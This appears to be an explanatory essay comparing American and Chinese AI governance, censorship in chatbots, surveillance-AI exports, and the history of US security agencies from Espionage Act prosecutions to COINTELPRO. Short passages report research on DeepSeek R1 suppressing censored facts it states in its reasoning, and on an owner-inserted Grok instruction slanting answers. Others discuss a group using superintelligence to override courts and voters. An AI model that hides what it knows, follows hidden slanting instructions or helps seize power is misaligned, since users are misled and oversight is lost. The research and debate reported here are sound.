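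The American rule covers only what the federal government buys. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should be accurate and admit when it is uncertain. Under "ideological neutrality", it should not favour what the order calls ideological dogmas, such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

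In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts, ask vendors for documents such as usage policies and summaries of the model's training, and give users a way to report bad answers. The guidance relies mostly on disclosure and sets no quota of questions that a model must refuse.

The Chinese measures apply to everyone who offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China, and a company that objects has to stay out of that market. The American order sets conditions on federal government purchases, so a company that objects loses its federal customers but can still sell the same model to everyone else. The order also states that the government should be hesitant to regulate how models behave in the private market.

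If Washington tried to impose a general duty, companies could challenge it under the First Amendment, although courts have not settled how far the amendment protects a chatbot's output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not ready to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that stage of the case.

The Constitution also limits the conditions that the government can attach to its money. Congress required groups that took federal money to fight AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, but the Supreme Court struck down the requirement in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). The government may decide what its money pays for, but it may not use that money to control what recipients say outside the work it funds.

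In practice the two countries differ less than their written rules suggest. Training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a company that wants federal contracts may adjust the one it sells to everybody. The officials who demand neutrality also decide which views count as dogma. Officials can pressure companies even without a rule about AI. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because some chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.

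A large difference remains. It is legal for an American company to sell the public a chatbot that criticises the president, but illegal for a Chinese company to offer one that criticises Xi Jinping.

### What the models refuse to say

For *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, in both Chinese and English. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

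Pan and Xu's findings suggest that Chinese developers deliberately restricted their models. Censors have already removed a great deal from the Chinese internet, so any model trained on Chinese text might inherit some of the gaps. But if that were the main cause, American models should do much worse in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu found that the language of the question mattered much less than the country the model came from.

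The study is limited because most of the models in it are now several generations old and its questions covered only Chinese politics, where Chinese companies have the most to fear.

CAISI, the American government's testing body, reached a similar result in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. CAISI did not test how often American models repeat misleading claims by the American government, so its result is better evidence about Chinese models than about the difference between the two countries.

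CAISI had downloaded DeepSeek's models and run them on its own servers, which avoided the filter in DeepSeek's app. That filter sometimes deleted an answer about a banned subject after the app had begun to display it. But a company can also train the model itself to refuse or to repeat the official line, and a model trained this way will still do so when someone downloads it and runs it elsewhere.

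The training seems to hide knowledge more than erase it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Peiran Qiu, Siyi Zhou and Emilio Ferrara, 2025) tested DeepSeek's R1 on 646 sensitive prompts. The model often included sensitive facts in its written reasoning but left them out of its answer.

Downloaded copies of R1 keep this censorship. Outsiders can remove most of it by careful retraining, though perhaps not permanently. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 on about 300 topics that China censors and released the result as R1 1776, which answered freely about Tiananmen and Taiwan. However, Can Rager and colleagues reported in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) that some of the refusals and party-approved answers returned when they ran a version of R1 1776 that stores its weights less precisely to save memory.

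American models have political leanings. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models. On 18 of 30 political questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left. A model's owner can also slant its answers. In February 2025, users found that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed it.

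Still, Americans could discover the Grok instruction, publish it and switch to a chatbot with different leanings. Chinese users can't legally do the same, because every public chatbot has to observe the same limits. The American advantage comes more from competition and a free press than from any virtue of American AI companies. That advantage would shrink considerably under Aschenbrenner's single project.

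People outside both countries can download a Chinese model and retrain it, but most of the best American models run only on their developers' servers, so users have to accept whatever limits the developers set.

### Who buys surveillance AI

A country can also affect politics elsewhere by selling other governments the tools to watch their citizens. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman assembled a database of 1,636 AI export deals with 136 importing countries for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023). Chinese companies had made 201 deals involving facial recognition, and American companies had made 128.

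The economists also found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest at home. Buyers of American AI showed no such pattern. Buyers of other advanced Chinese technologies didn't either, which makes it less likely that Chinese companies just do more business with autocrats in general.

Political institutions also tended to get worse in countries that bought Chinese surveillance AI, but it is hard to know whether the technology contributed. A government planning a crackdown may buy cameras and weaken the courts in the same year, and it might have carried out the crackdown without the cameras.

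Evidence from China suggests that facial recognition helps suppress protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the same four economists found that Chinese local governments bought more of the technology after episodes of unrest. Good weather usually brings out more protesters, but the effect was smaller in places that had bought more facial recognition.

The American record also has faults. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that American companies, including IBM, had done much to design and build China's surveillance system, and had kept selling to the Chinese police despite warnings about how the police would use the technology.

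This trade is probably the most realistic way for Chinese AI to damage pluralism abroad, because China only has to sell a useful product to rulers who already want it. It doesn't need a decisive advantage or any wish to spread its ideology. The present American lead does little to stop the trade, since a police force can identify protesters with software seven months behind the best.

### Would a Chinese-led future be worse?

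These findings all concern fairly weak AI. What a government would do with superintelligence is much harder to know, and people who worry about AI disagree about it. In April 2025, Tomás B. raised the question in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* on LessWrong, an online forum where many of them gather. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can.

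Erich Grunewald gave one of the best replies in favour of the United States. He wrote that Chinese censorship would make it harder for the world to learn of reckless decisions and early accidents, and that American voters, courts, journalists and non-profit groups might be able to stop somebody who tried to seize power with an early AGI. Another commenter objected that the leading AI companies publish little in either country. That is a fair point about research, but American employees can resign and talk to reporters without expecting the police to arrest them.

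The most serious objection came from a commenter called sanyer, who argued that checks and balances work because nobody in a democracy is much stronger than everyone else combined. A group that controlled a superintelligence would be that strong, and could ignore courts and voters in the United States as easily as in China. Mitchell Porter went further and suggested that the differences among human political systems would be almost negligible next to such power.

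If they are right, American institutions offer little protection once somebody has complete control. But gaining that control would take months or years, during which the leading group would still need money, chips, electricity and employees, and a legislature or a court could intervene. China has few independent institutions that could do the same.

Some people doubt that a Chinese victory in AI would be as bleak as it sounds. Governments censor critics largely because they fear losing power. If superintelligence made the Chinese Communist Party impossible to overthrow, the party would have less to fear from a satirical novel or a street protest, and might let people say more than they can today.

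The recent past suggests that the party wouldn't relax its control just because it felt secure. It faced no serious rival when Xi took over in 2012, and it tightened its control anyway. Freedom House's *China* describes a multiyear crackdown that has devastated civil society. AI also makes censorship cheaper, so a government could keep doing it out of habit even if the danger had passed. If the party did relax, its subjects would have roughly the freedom people had in British Hong Kong. Their lives might be much better than those of Chinese dissidents now, but they still couldn't replace their rulers.

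Another argument for the American side is that moral progress depends on public dissent. People came to reject slavery and to accept that women should vote because dissenters kept arguing in public until they persuaded others. Our descendants will also need to be able to argue if they are to discover what we are getting wrong, perhaps in how we treat animals. Aschenbrenner's case from uncertainty about values rests on a similar idea.

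Autocrats have sometimes reformed faster than democracies. Tsar Alexander II freed Russia's serfs in 1861, while the United States needed a civil war to abolish slavery four years later. The Chinese Communists outlawed child marriage and concubinage in 1950, soon after they took power. But a ruler who can impose a reform can also withdraw it. The Soviet Union legalised abortion in 1920, and Stalin banned it again in 1936. Reforming autocrats also borrowed many of their ideas from countries where people had argued about them openly, and no such countries would remain if one unfree order covered the whole world.

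None of this is an argument about Chinese culture, as Taiwan's ratings make clear. It is an argument about one-party rule.

One commenter, sammyboiz, expected American billionaires to keep the gains from AGI and thought that the Communist Party would share them more fairly. He considered fair sharing at least a hundred times more important than free speech. Jackson Wagner replied that Xi's record was mixed. Xi does seem to care about ending poverty, but he has warned against "welfarism" that makes people lazy, and his government has built a police state in Xinjiang that goes beyond anything the United States has done to its own citizens. People who can't remove their rulers also have no way to insist on their share if the rulers change their minds.

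The case for an American lead is weakest for the nearly four-fifths of humanity who live in neither country and could not vote in either system. Afterimage, a non-American commenter, said he could see no clear winner if he simply compared the two countries' leaders. He thought the best argument for the United States was that Trump would be gone in less than four years.

Defenders of an American lead can also point out that Americans are free to take up a foreigner's cause in the press, in Congress and at the ballot box, and sometimes do, while a Chinese citizen who campaigned against Beijing's foreign policy would risk prison. That is a real advantage, but it depends on whether Americans care enough to use it, because American law gives foreigners abroad little protection of their own. When the AIDS funding case returned to the Supreme Court in 2020, the justices ruled that the American groups'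 foreign affiliates had no First Amendment rights, so the government could make them adopt the policy it could not force on the American groups.

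## Whether foreign rivalry makes a free state less free

American democracy ratings fell in 2025 while American companies led the world in AI, so a lead does not by itself keep a country free. Whether a lead helps depends partly on how foreign rivalry affects a free country, and people who have studied earlier rivalries disagree about that.

On one view, danger from abroad makes citizens accept secrecy and a stronger executive. A country that felt safe could then allow more freedom, so a secure American lead should make the United States freer. On the opposite view, rivalry restrains a government because it has to keep its own citizens loyal and win over other countries while it competes. A government with no serious rival would have less reason to treat either well.

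### How danger strengthens the state

Alexander Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist* (1787) that constant danger pushes even freedom-loving nations towards institutions that destroy their rights. He thought Britain had escaped this because it was an island with a strong navy and didn't need a large army at home.

The German historian Otto Hintze developed this into a general theory in a 1906 lecture, *Military Organization and the Organization of the State*. Prussia had open borders and strong neighbours, so its rulers built a standing army, then a bureaucracy to pay for it, and broke the power of the assemblies that opposed them. England relied on its navy, which was poorly suited to coercing parliament. In Hintze's account, secure borders allowed representative government to develop.

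Countries exposed to foreign threats don't always build strong states. The Dutch fought Spain on and off for eighty years without adopting an absolute monarchy. The Polish nobility kept its liberties and denied its kings a large army, but by 1795 Poland's neighbours had divided the whole country among themselves. Poland's partition shows why rulers of exposed countries may think they need a strong state.

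In *The Garrison State*, Harold Lasswell (1941) described how far foreign rivalry might reduce freedom in a state with modern technology. In a garrison state, soldiers, whom he called "specialists on violence", replace businessmen as the most powerful group. Lasswell thought air power made this more likely because bombers put the whole population in danger, so a government at war had to manage everyone's work and morale. Its officers would therefore learn management and public relations. They would suppress rival parties, hold plebiscites instead of elections, and put suspects and unskilled workers into forced labour, while still calling the system a democracy.

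Lasswell offered this as a probable future, not a firm prediction, and neither Britain nor the United States came close to the full garrison state. His account of how such a state sustains itself is more useful: its rulers need war scares to make people accept sacrifices, and they feel threatened when people grow comfortable. Such a state might not relax after defeating a rival, because its rulers would want another danger. Lasswell also asked whether the garrison state might first appear as a single world-state under one dominant power, which would have no foreign enemy.

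In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that the American government grows like a ratchet. It expands in each crisis and shrinks afterwards, but never quite to the size it would otherwise have been. In his account, emergency powers outlast the danger because officials want to keep their offices, businesses come to depend on the new programmes, and the public gets used to them. In 1933, for example, Franklin Roosevelt closed the nation's banks under a law that Congress had passed in 1917 for the war against Germany.

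Many emergency powers do disappear. The government ended press censorship in 1945 and most rationing soon afterwards, and it stopped drafting men in 1973. Higgs's claim is about the government's total authority, and it is hard to test because nobody can observe what that total would have been without the crisis.

### How rivalry can discipline a government

In the early 1950s, rivalry with the Soviet Union gave the American government a reason to oppose racial segregation. The two were competing for the support of newly independent countries in Asia and Africa, where people could read about how white Americans treated black Americans. Inkstick's *Foreign Policy Lessons From Brown v. Board of Education* quotes Justice Department lawyers in that case, which ended in a 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated public schools. They told the Court that discrimination "furnishes grist for the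 Communist propaganda mills".

In *Brown as a Cold War Case*, the legal historian Mary Dudziak (2004) treats *Brown v. Board of Education* as part of the history of the Cold War. The justices had already faced Cold War questions in cases about suspected communists, so they were receptive to the government's lawyers. Dudziak also uses this history to argue that the ruling was not inevitable.

Dudziak is careful not to overstate how much foreign opinion achieved. A new legal rule improved the American image whether or not any school admitted a black child, and ten years later only about 1% of black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. In *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative*, she points out that the Court was upholding loyalty oaths in the same period. Segregationists also invoked the Cold War, accusing civil rights activists of communist ties.

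In 1950 the State Department took away the singer Paul Robeson's passport, partly because he criticised American racism while abroad. A government that worries about its reputation can improve its conduct or silence the people who describe it, and the American government did both.

Research on voting rights gives the discipline view more support. The historian Alexander Keyssar argues in *The Right to Vote* (2000) that nearly all major expansions of the American franchise came during or soon after wars. Woodrow Wilson told the Senate in 1918 that votes for women were vital to winning the war, and the states ratified the Nineteenth Amendment two years later. During the Vietnam War, campaigners argued that men old enough to be drafted were old enough to vote, and in 1971 the voting age fell to 18.

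War can't be the whole explanation, since women won the vote without one in New Zealand in 1893 and in Finland in 1906. Philip Klinkner and Rogers Smith give a more careful account in *The Unsteady March* (1999). They find that black Americans made large gains only when three things coincided: a war that needed black soldiers and workers, an enemy whose ideology led American leaders to stress equality, and organised protest at home.

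The Second World War met all three conditions. In *Smith v. Allwright* (1944), the Supreme Court ruled that the Texas Democratic Party could not bar black people from voting in its primaries. The NAACP, a black civil rights organisation, lobbied the Roosevelt administration hard for support in the case, according to a Washington Monthly review of Cliff Sloan's book on the wartime Court. Sloan thinks the war influenced every major rights ruling of those years.

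A race in AI seems much less likely to produce this kind of bargain. It requires chips, electricity and several thousand skilled people, so the government doesn't need much from everyone else. The government still wants allies and foreign customers, though, so the pressure Dudziak describes could survive better than the pressure from mass armies.

Foreign rivalry first restricted freedom in Taiwan and later helped expand it. The Nationalist government used the threat from mainland China to justify 38 years of martial law. It lifted martial law in 1987 and later allowed free national elections, partly to keep American sympathy after Washington switched recognition to Beijing. Taiwan still faces that threat, but it now scores higher than the United States on V-Dem's liberal index.

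### Why the United States did not become a garrison state

After 1945 the United States faced a nuclear-armed rival and could no longer rely on two oceans for protection. If foreign threats lead countries to build more powerful states, it should have built a much more powerful one. Friedberg (2000), in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, asks why the American state became only moderately more powerful.

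He examines five ways Washington built military power between 1945 and about 1961: raising money, finding soldiers, producing arms, funding research and supporting the industries that defence needed. He finds that in each case the serious alternatives would have required a stronger and more intrusive government. President Truman, for instance, wanted all young men to have military training, but Congress never put the plan into effect. The government also came to buy most of its weapons from private companies instead of making them in its own arsenals.

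Friedberg gives two main reasons. The Constitution divides power between the president and Congress, which gave opponents of each plan many chances to block it. Americans, including many who ran the central government, also distrusted it. He thinks the resulting restraint kept the economy healthy and helped the United States outlast the Soviet Union.

The political scientist Stephen Krasner suggested roughly that nuclear weapons offer a simpler explanation, since they let a government deter attack without controlling much of society. Friedberg replies that the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too and remained highly centralised, so the weapons didn't determine the American choice. Domin (2002), reviewing the book, found its case for the importance of anti-government feeling convincing.

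Friedberg notes that many southern Democrats who wanted a weaker federal government were also racists. The divided institutions that obstructed a garrison state also let southern senators obstruct civil rights laws, so a limited state protected some people's freedom much better than others'.

Aschenbrenner's single project would concentrate more power in Washington than most of the plans that Friedberg's politicians rejected. If Americans are still strongly suspicious of government, they may stop such a project or force it to share power. But Friedberg is explaining a choice that Americans made in the 1950s, and Americans today could choose differently.

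In *Double Government*, the legal scholar Michael Glennon (2014) in effect replies that even if the state stayed fairly small, elected officials lost control of the part that handles security. He calls judicial review of security policy negligible, congressional oversight dysfunctional and presidential control nominal. According to BU Law's *In Matters of National Security, the President No Longer Decides, He Presides*, the real policymakers are the hundreds of managers who run the departments and agencies. In *From Imperial Presidency to Double Government*, Glennon cites the fact that presidents keep their predecessors' security programmes, whatever they promised as candidates.

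Presidents may also keep those programmes because they face the same threats. Reason's review of Glennon's book reports that the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith prefers this explanation. *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government* calls Glennon's theory only partly correct and notes that the White House led recent changes in policy towards Iran, Israel and Cuba.

Glennon is probably more right about routine programmes than about matters a president cares about personally. Electing a different president won't do much to correct security policy if managers run it. Presidential control gives voters more influence, but it also makes it easier for a president to use the agencies against opponents.

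### How the Supreme Court has ruled in wartime

Historical examples are easy to find for either view. For more systematic evidence, Epstein, Ho and colleagues (2005), in *The Supreme Court During Crisis*, examined all 3,344 civil rights and liberties cases that the Supreme Court heard and decided with a signed opinion in its 1941 to 2001 terms. The justices heard 23% of these cases during one of five wars: the Second World War, Korea, Vietnam, the Gulf War and Afghanistan.

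The Court happened to be more liberal during the war years, so simply comparing wartime and peacetime rulings would mislead. Epstein, Ho and colleagues explain in a shorter account, *The Effect of War on the Supreme Court*, that the ideal experiment would rerun history without the war and have the justices decide the same case again. Since that is impossible, they matched wartime cases with peacetime ones that were similar in how liberal the Court was, how the lower court had ruled, how prominent the case was and when the justices heard it.

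Few cases match exactly on all of these, so one version of the method combines them into a propensity score,

e(X) = P(T = 1 | X),

which is the estimated probability that a case with features X reached the Court in wartime (T = 1). Cases with similar scores should be alike, on average, in those features. If people who claim a violation of their rights still win less often in the wartime cases, the war is the likeliest reason, unless the researchers have left out something important.

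In cases unrelated to the war, claimants won about ten percentage points less often during wartime. Other versions of the method gave drops of seven to 16 points. Claimants won about 49% of the time after 1953, so a ten-point drop would eliminate roughly one in five of their wins. The drop was 13 points in First Amendment cases, ten in civil rights cases and eight in criminal procedure cases. The effect was consistent during the Second World War but small during Vietnam.

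Epstein and colleagues compared cases arising from a war, such as those about the draft or war protests, that the justices heard during the war with those they heard afterwards, and found no detectable difference. They suggest that in these cases the justices stop weighing liberty against security and instead ask whether Congress authorised what the president did. This explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the results.

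The effect may also be missing because the sample is small. Only 62 cases both arose from a war and reached the Court during one. The standard error is about 12 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 25 points to a rise of about 23. Epstein and colleagues say they would have found a large effect, but they could easily have missed one as large as the effect on ordinary cases.

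The losses they did find were temporary, since rulings returned to normal in peacetime. Levey (2013) found that the September 11 attacks made the Court more conservative on civil liberties and criminal appeals only in its 2001 and 2002 terms. These findings count against a ratchet in how the justices vote, but they don't refute Higgs, because a law the Court upholds in wartime can stay in force long after the justices' votes return to normal.

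The study also can't show what a long rivalry does without a war, because Epstein and colleagues counted the Cold War as peacetime, apart from Korea and Vietnam. Many of their peacetime cases therefore come from years of intense competition with the Soviet Union. For the same reason, their finding that civil rights claimants did worse in wartime doesn't contradict Dudziak. The justices first heard *Brown* during the Korean War but ruled almost ten months after the armistice. Competition over AI has so far looked more like the Cold War than the Second World War.

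### Racing for a lead and holding one

People who want an American lead in AI often promise that the country will be far enough ahead to feel safe for years. But the measures they propose, such as secret laboratories and tighter control of researchers, are suited to a race in which a rival is close enough to overtake the United States.

During a race, the threat view predicts more secrecy and wider emergency powers, while the discipline view predicts concessions to the citizens and allies whose help the government needs. Both can happen at once, as they did in the 1950s. The predictions conflict once a country has a secure lead. The threat view then predicts less repression because the government has less to fear, and the discipline view predicts worse behavior because competition no longer restrains it.

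The worst outcome for pluralism would be if Higgs and Dudziak were both right. The government would gain new powers during the race and keep most of them afterwards, when it no longer had to impress other countries. The best outcome would resemble Hintze's England, where security gave people room to limit the state. But England's security came from the sea, which no rival could steal or copy. A country with a lead in AI might have to keep defending it, and an American lead of about seven months has not ended the race.

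Advocates of an American lead in AI can reply that losing would be worse. The National Interest's *Foreign War Has Not Made America a Garrison State* describes the same argument in earlier debates. Opponents of American involvement in foreign wars warned that it would create a garrison state, and supporters answered that if Germany conquered Europe, the United States would have to stay armed and mobilised permanently. That argument was strong in 1941, when Germany had already conquered much of Europe. It is much weaker for AI unless a Chinese lead would be decisive.

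A country more powerful than all others can still have war scares. The United States had no equal in 2001, a decade after the Soviet collapse, yet George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51% to 86% within a week of the September 11 attacks. Epstein and colleagues cite a poll taken that autumn in which large majorities supported every proposed police power except holding terrorist suspects indefinitely without charge.

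### Five tests of a security institution's record

Theory leaves it open whether a lead would relax the American state, so the record of its security institutions matters a great deal. Five questions help in judging each episode:

1. Whom did the institution target? Catching foreign spies is part of its job. Pursuing opposition parties, journalists or peaceful protesters damages political competition.
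2. Under what law did it act? People can challenge a public statute in court or press Congress to repeal it, but they can't do either with a secret order they have never heard of.
3. How did its conduct come to light? If an inspector or a committee discovered the abuse, oversight worked. If the public needed a leak or a burglary to learn of it, there may be other abuses that nobody has found.
4. How long did correction take? It also matters whether the correction came while officials still felt threatened, since a check that works only after the danger has passed is little help during a long race.
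5. Did the correction last? Officials may revive an abandoned practice under another name, or a later Congress may remove the limits.

In 1942 the army began removing about 120,000 people from the West Coast and interning them in camps because they were of Japanese descent. Most were American citizens. The army acted under a public order from President Roosevelt, and Congress made disobedience a crime. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). The camps were public knowledge, but researchers did not show until the early 1980s that government lawyers had withheld evidence from the Court.

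The last camp closed in 1946, after the war, and Congress apologised and paid compensation in 1988. The Supreme Court rejected *Korematsu* only in 2018, in the same decision that upheld President Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries.

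## American security agencies and political freedom at home, 1917 to 2001

We can apply the same five tests to the rest of the 20th-century record to check Aschenbrenner's claim that American institutions have held up. In some of the main cases, the government restricted dissent openly under published orders, and in others its agencies worked in secret, often for decades.

### What the government did openly

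The Espionage Act of 1917 made it a crime to obstruct military recruiting or encourage disloyalty in the armed forces, and a 1918 amendment banned abusive language about the government. Prosecutors brought hundreds of cases over anti-war statements, according to *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), a report by the Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate. Eugene Debs, who had won 6% of the presidential vote as the Socialist candidate in 1912, received a ten-year sentence for a speech. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld his conviction in March 1919, four months after the fighting ended. Debs ran for president from prison in 1920, won more than 900,000 votes, and was freed at Christmas 1921 after President Harding commuted his sentence.

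In 1919 anarchists sent bombs to officials and damaged the home of Attorney General A. Mitchell Palmer. His agents responded that November and the following January by seizing thousands of immigrants they considered radicals, many without warrants. But Palmer needed the Labor Department to deport them. Louis Post, who was running the department in the spring of 1920, read the files and cancelled well over a thousand deportation warrants. Some congressmen tried to impeach him but gave up after he testified. This is one of the best American examples of an official stopping an abuse while the public was still frightened. Post could do it only because the law split the power between two departments.

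In 1924 a later attorney general, Harlan Fiske Stone, told the agency that became the FBI to investigate illegal conduct and leave political opinions alone. He also put J. Edgar Hoover, who had helped plan the raids, in charge of the agency. Stone's rule lasted until 1936, when President Roosevelt privately asked Hoover to report on fascists and communists.

Others in the government were sometimes more repressive than Hoover. He and military intelligence opposed the internment of Japanese Americans in 1942. An army general and West Coast politicians pressed for it, and an elected president approved it.

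President Truman ordered loyalty checks on all civilian federal employees in 1947, after Soviet intelligence had recruited American officials during the war. But loyalty boards could dismiss people on the word of informers whom the accused never met. Dorothy Bailey, a government training officer, lost her job because unnamed people called her a communist. Her dismissal stood because the Supreme Court split four to four in 1951. In *Cole v. Young* (1956) the Court confined summary dismissals to jobs that affected national security.

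The Church Committee thought that open measures like these differed fundamentally from secret ones, because the victims knew what was happening and could go to court. That is true, but going to court did little for Debs, Bailey or the interned families at the time. Openness helped mainly because Americans could keep arguing about the cases afterwards. The Supreme Court took 50 years to replace the reasoning it had used to uphold Debs's conviction. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), it ruled that the government may punish advocacy only when a speaker intends to incite imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed.

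### COINTELPRO

In August 1956 the FBI began a secret counterintelligence program, or COINTELPRO, to disrupt the American Communist Party. It later added programmes against the Socialist Workers Party (1961), the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups (1964), what it called black nationalist groups (1967) and the New Left (1968). According to the Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), the FBI approved 2,370 actions, more than half of them against the Communist Party.

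FBI field agents usually proposed actions to headquarters, where supervisors weighed the likely harm against the expected benefit. They approved anonymous letters accusing people of adultery, calls to employers to get people fired, and false rumours that a member of a group was a police informer, which could get that person killed if the group was violent. When investigators asked whether luck or planning explained why nobody had died, the official who ran the programme against black groups replied, "Oh, it just happened that way." In Chicago, the FBI told a street gang's leader that the Black Panthers planned to kill him, hoping he would retaliate.

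The FBI chose its targets more loosely over time. The Communist Party had helped Soviet spies in the 1930s and 1940s, so the FBI had reason to watch it. The Socialist Workers Party had done nothing similar, and the FBI later conceded that the party had never engaged in organised violence. In the memo that opened the programme, the FBI complained that the party was running candidates for office and supporting racial integration. By 1968 nobody at the FBI could define "New Left" more precisely than as an attitude.

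The FBI's programme against the Klan was an exception, because it kept mostly to its original targets, some of whom had committed murders that southern police would not investigate, and used fewer of the most harmful techniques. In 1964 FBI agents made the arrests after Klansmen killed three civil rights workers in Mississippi, and the King Institute's *Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* treats those arrests as a sign of some public commitment to civil rights. But one paid informer in the Klan beat black people with chains while working for the government.

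FBI officials said they had turned to covert methods because the Supreme Court had made it nearly impossible to prosecute communists. That can only partly explain the change, since the main ruling, *Yates v. United States*, came ten months after the first programme began. Still, relying on courts carries a risk, because a ruling may stop an agency from doing something openly but leave it free to do something worse in secret.

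Several attorneys general and members of Congress received hints about the Communist and Klan programmes, but the Church Committee found no record that any of them had asked for more information. The FBI could not show that it had told any outsider about the other three programmes. One former attorney general testified that he had been too busy to know what the FBI was doing, and another said that, as a matter of political reality, he couldn't have stopped it.

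The wider surveillance behind these programmes produced few criminal cases. Between 1960 and 1974 the FBI conducted more than 500,000 investigations of people and groups it considered subversive, but nobody had been prosecuted since 1957 under the laws against planning or advocating the government's overthrow. Congress's auditors estimated that 1.3% of the FBI's domestic intelligence investigations in 1974 led to a conviction. Surveillance may prevent violence without producing a conviction, and the Church Committee agreed that informers had prevented some. But the FBI gained advance knowledge of any activity, legal or illegal, in only about 2% of the 1974 investigations.

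### The campaign against Martin Luther King

The FBI opened a security investigation of King's organisation, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, in 1962 because it suspected that two of his advisers were communists. The National Archives' *Findings on MLK Assassination* contains the account of a House committee that reinvestigated King's murder in the late 1970s. According to the committee, the FBI's Atlanta office had already reported in April 1962 that communists had no significant influence on King. In August 1963, analysts at FBI headquarters concluded that the Communist Party had largely failed to win over black Americans.

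Hoover rejected their report and compared it to earlier assurances that Fidel Castro was not a communist. A few days later King gave his "I Have a Dream" speech. The evidence had not changed, but William Sullivan, who ran the division that had written the report, was no longer willing to contradict Hoover. He told his superiors that Hoover was right and called King "the most dangerous Negro of the future in this Nation".

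Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved taps on Martin Luther King's phones on 10 October 1963. Today in Civil Liberties History's *AG Robert Kennedy Approves FBI Wiretaps on Martin Luther King* attributes his decision to pressure from FBI director J. Edgar Hoover. The FBI didn't need Kennedy's approval to put microphones in King's hotel rooms, because a 1954 memo from an earlier attorney general let the director install them on his own authority. Agents recorded King's private life and his conversations with government officials until June 1966.

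In December 1963 Sullivan met colleagues to discuss how to neutralise King as a leader, and within two weeks he authorised a proposal to promote a replacement. In November 1964, shortly after Hoover publicly called King a notorious liar, King received a package containing a tape from the hotel microphones and an anonymous letter. The letter gave him 34 days and said there was "but one way out", which King and his advisers understood as a demand that he kill himself. Sullivan admitted a part in the scheme and said Hoover had authorised it, but the two men had fallen out by then, and the House committee couldn't establish who was responsible.

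The FBI also tried to block donations to King's organisation and honorary degrees for him, and it briefed congressmen, White House staff and journalists on his private life. It recruited a black minister, Elder Lightfoot Solomon Michaux, to help discredit King, according to *Bureau Clergyman* (2018). Several journalists declined to print the material, but they didn't tell their readers that the FBI was offering it.

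The House committee found no evidence that the FBI had taken part in King's murder. It concluded that the campaign lasted so long because Hoover disliked King, who had criticised the FBI for neglecting civil rights cases, and that national security was a convenient excuse. Nicholas Katzenbach, who followed Kennedy as attorney general, called the campaign unlawful and said its extent had shocked him (*Statement of Nicholas deB. Katzenbach, Former Attorney General of the United States*). Yet the House committee found that he had learned of some of the hotel microphones, at least after agents installed them. The record is still incomplete. Garrow (2019), in *The troubling legacy of Martin Luther King*, notes that a judge ordered the wiretap summaries sealed in 1977, although the Justice Department had already made the FBI share many of its King records with the Senate.

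### How COINTELPRO came out

On the night of 8 March 1971 a group calling itself the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took nearly all its files. The burglars mailed copies to newspapers and members of Congress. *The Washington Post* published the story even though the attorney general had asked it not to. On 27 April Hoover ended COINTELPRO "for security reasons", but he allowed agents to propose similar actions case by case. The Church Committee later found three such actions after that date.

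One of the stolen papers bore the word COINTELPRO, a term unknown outside the FBI. NBC reporter Carl Stern sued under the Freedom of Information Act to find out what it meant and obtained the first documents explaining it in late 1973. The Socialist Workers Party also sued that year, and in 1986 a federal judge awarded it $264,000. Two senior FBI officials were convicted in 1980 over break-ins during a hunt for left-wing bombers, but President Reagan pardoned them a few months later. The FBI never caught the people who stole the papers, several of whom told their story in 2014.

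### The CIA and the NSA at home

The law that created the CIA in 1947 barred it from police work and internal security. But in August 1967, under pressure from President Johnson, the agency set up what became Operation CHAOS, a group to look for foreign influence on American protesters. *Special Operations Group*, from the 1975 inquiry by Vice President Nelson Rockefeller's commission, reports that the operation had files on 7,200 Americans and an index of more than 300,000 people and organisations.

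The CIA kept reporting that it could find no significant foreign connection, and Presidents Johnson and Nixon responded by demanding more spying. Their staffs took the finding as a sign that the agency hadn't looked hard enough, and asked what it needed to fill the gaps. The operation grew to 52 people. In 1969 the CIA's director, Richard Helms, sent one of its studies to Henry Kissinger and wrote that part of it lay outside the agency's charter and would be embarrassing if anyone learned of it.

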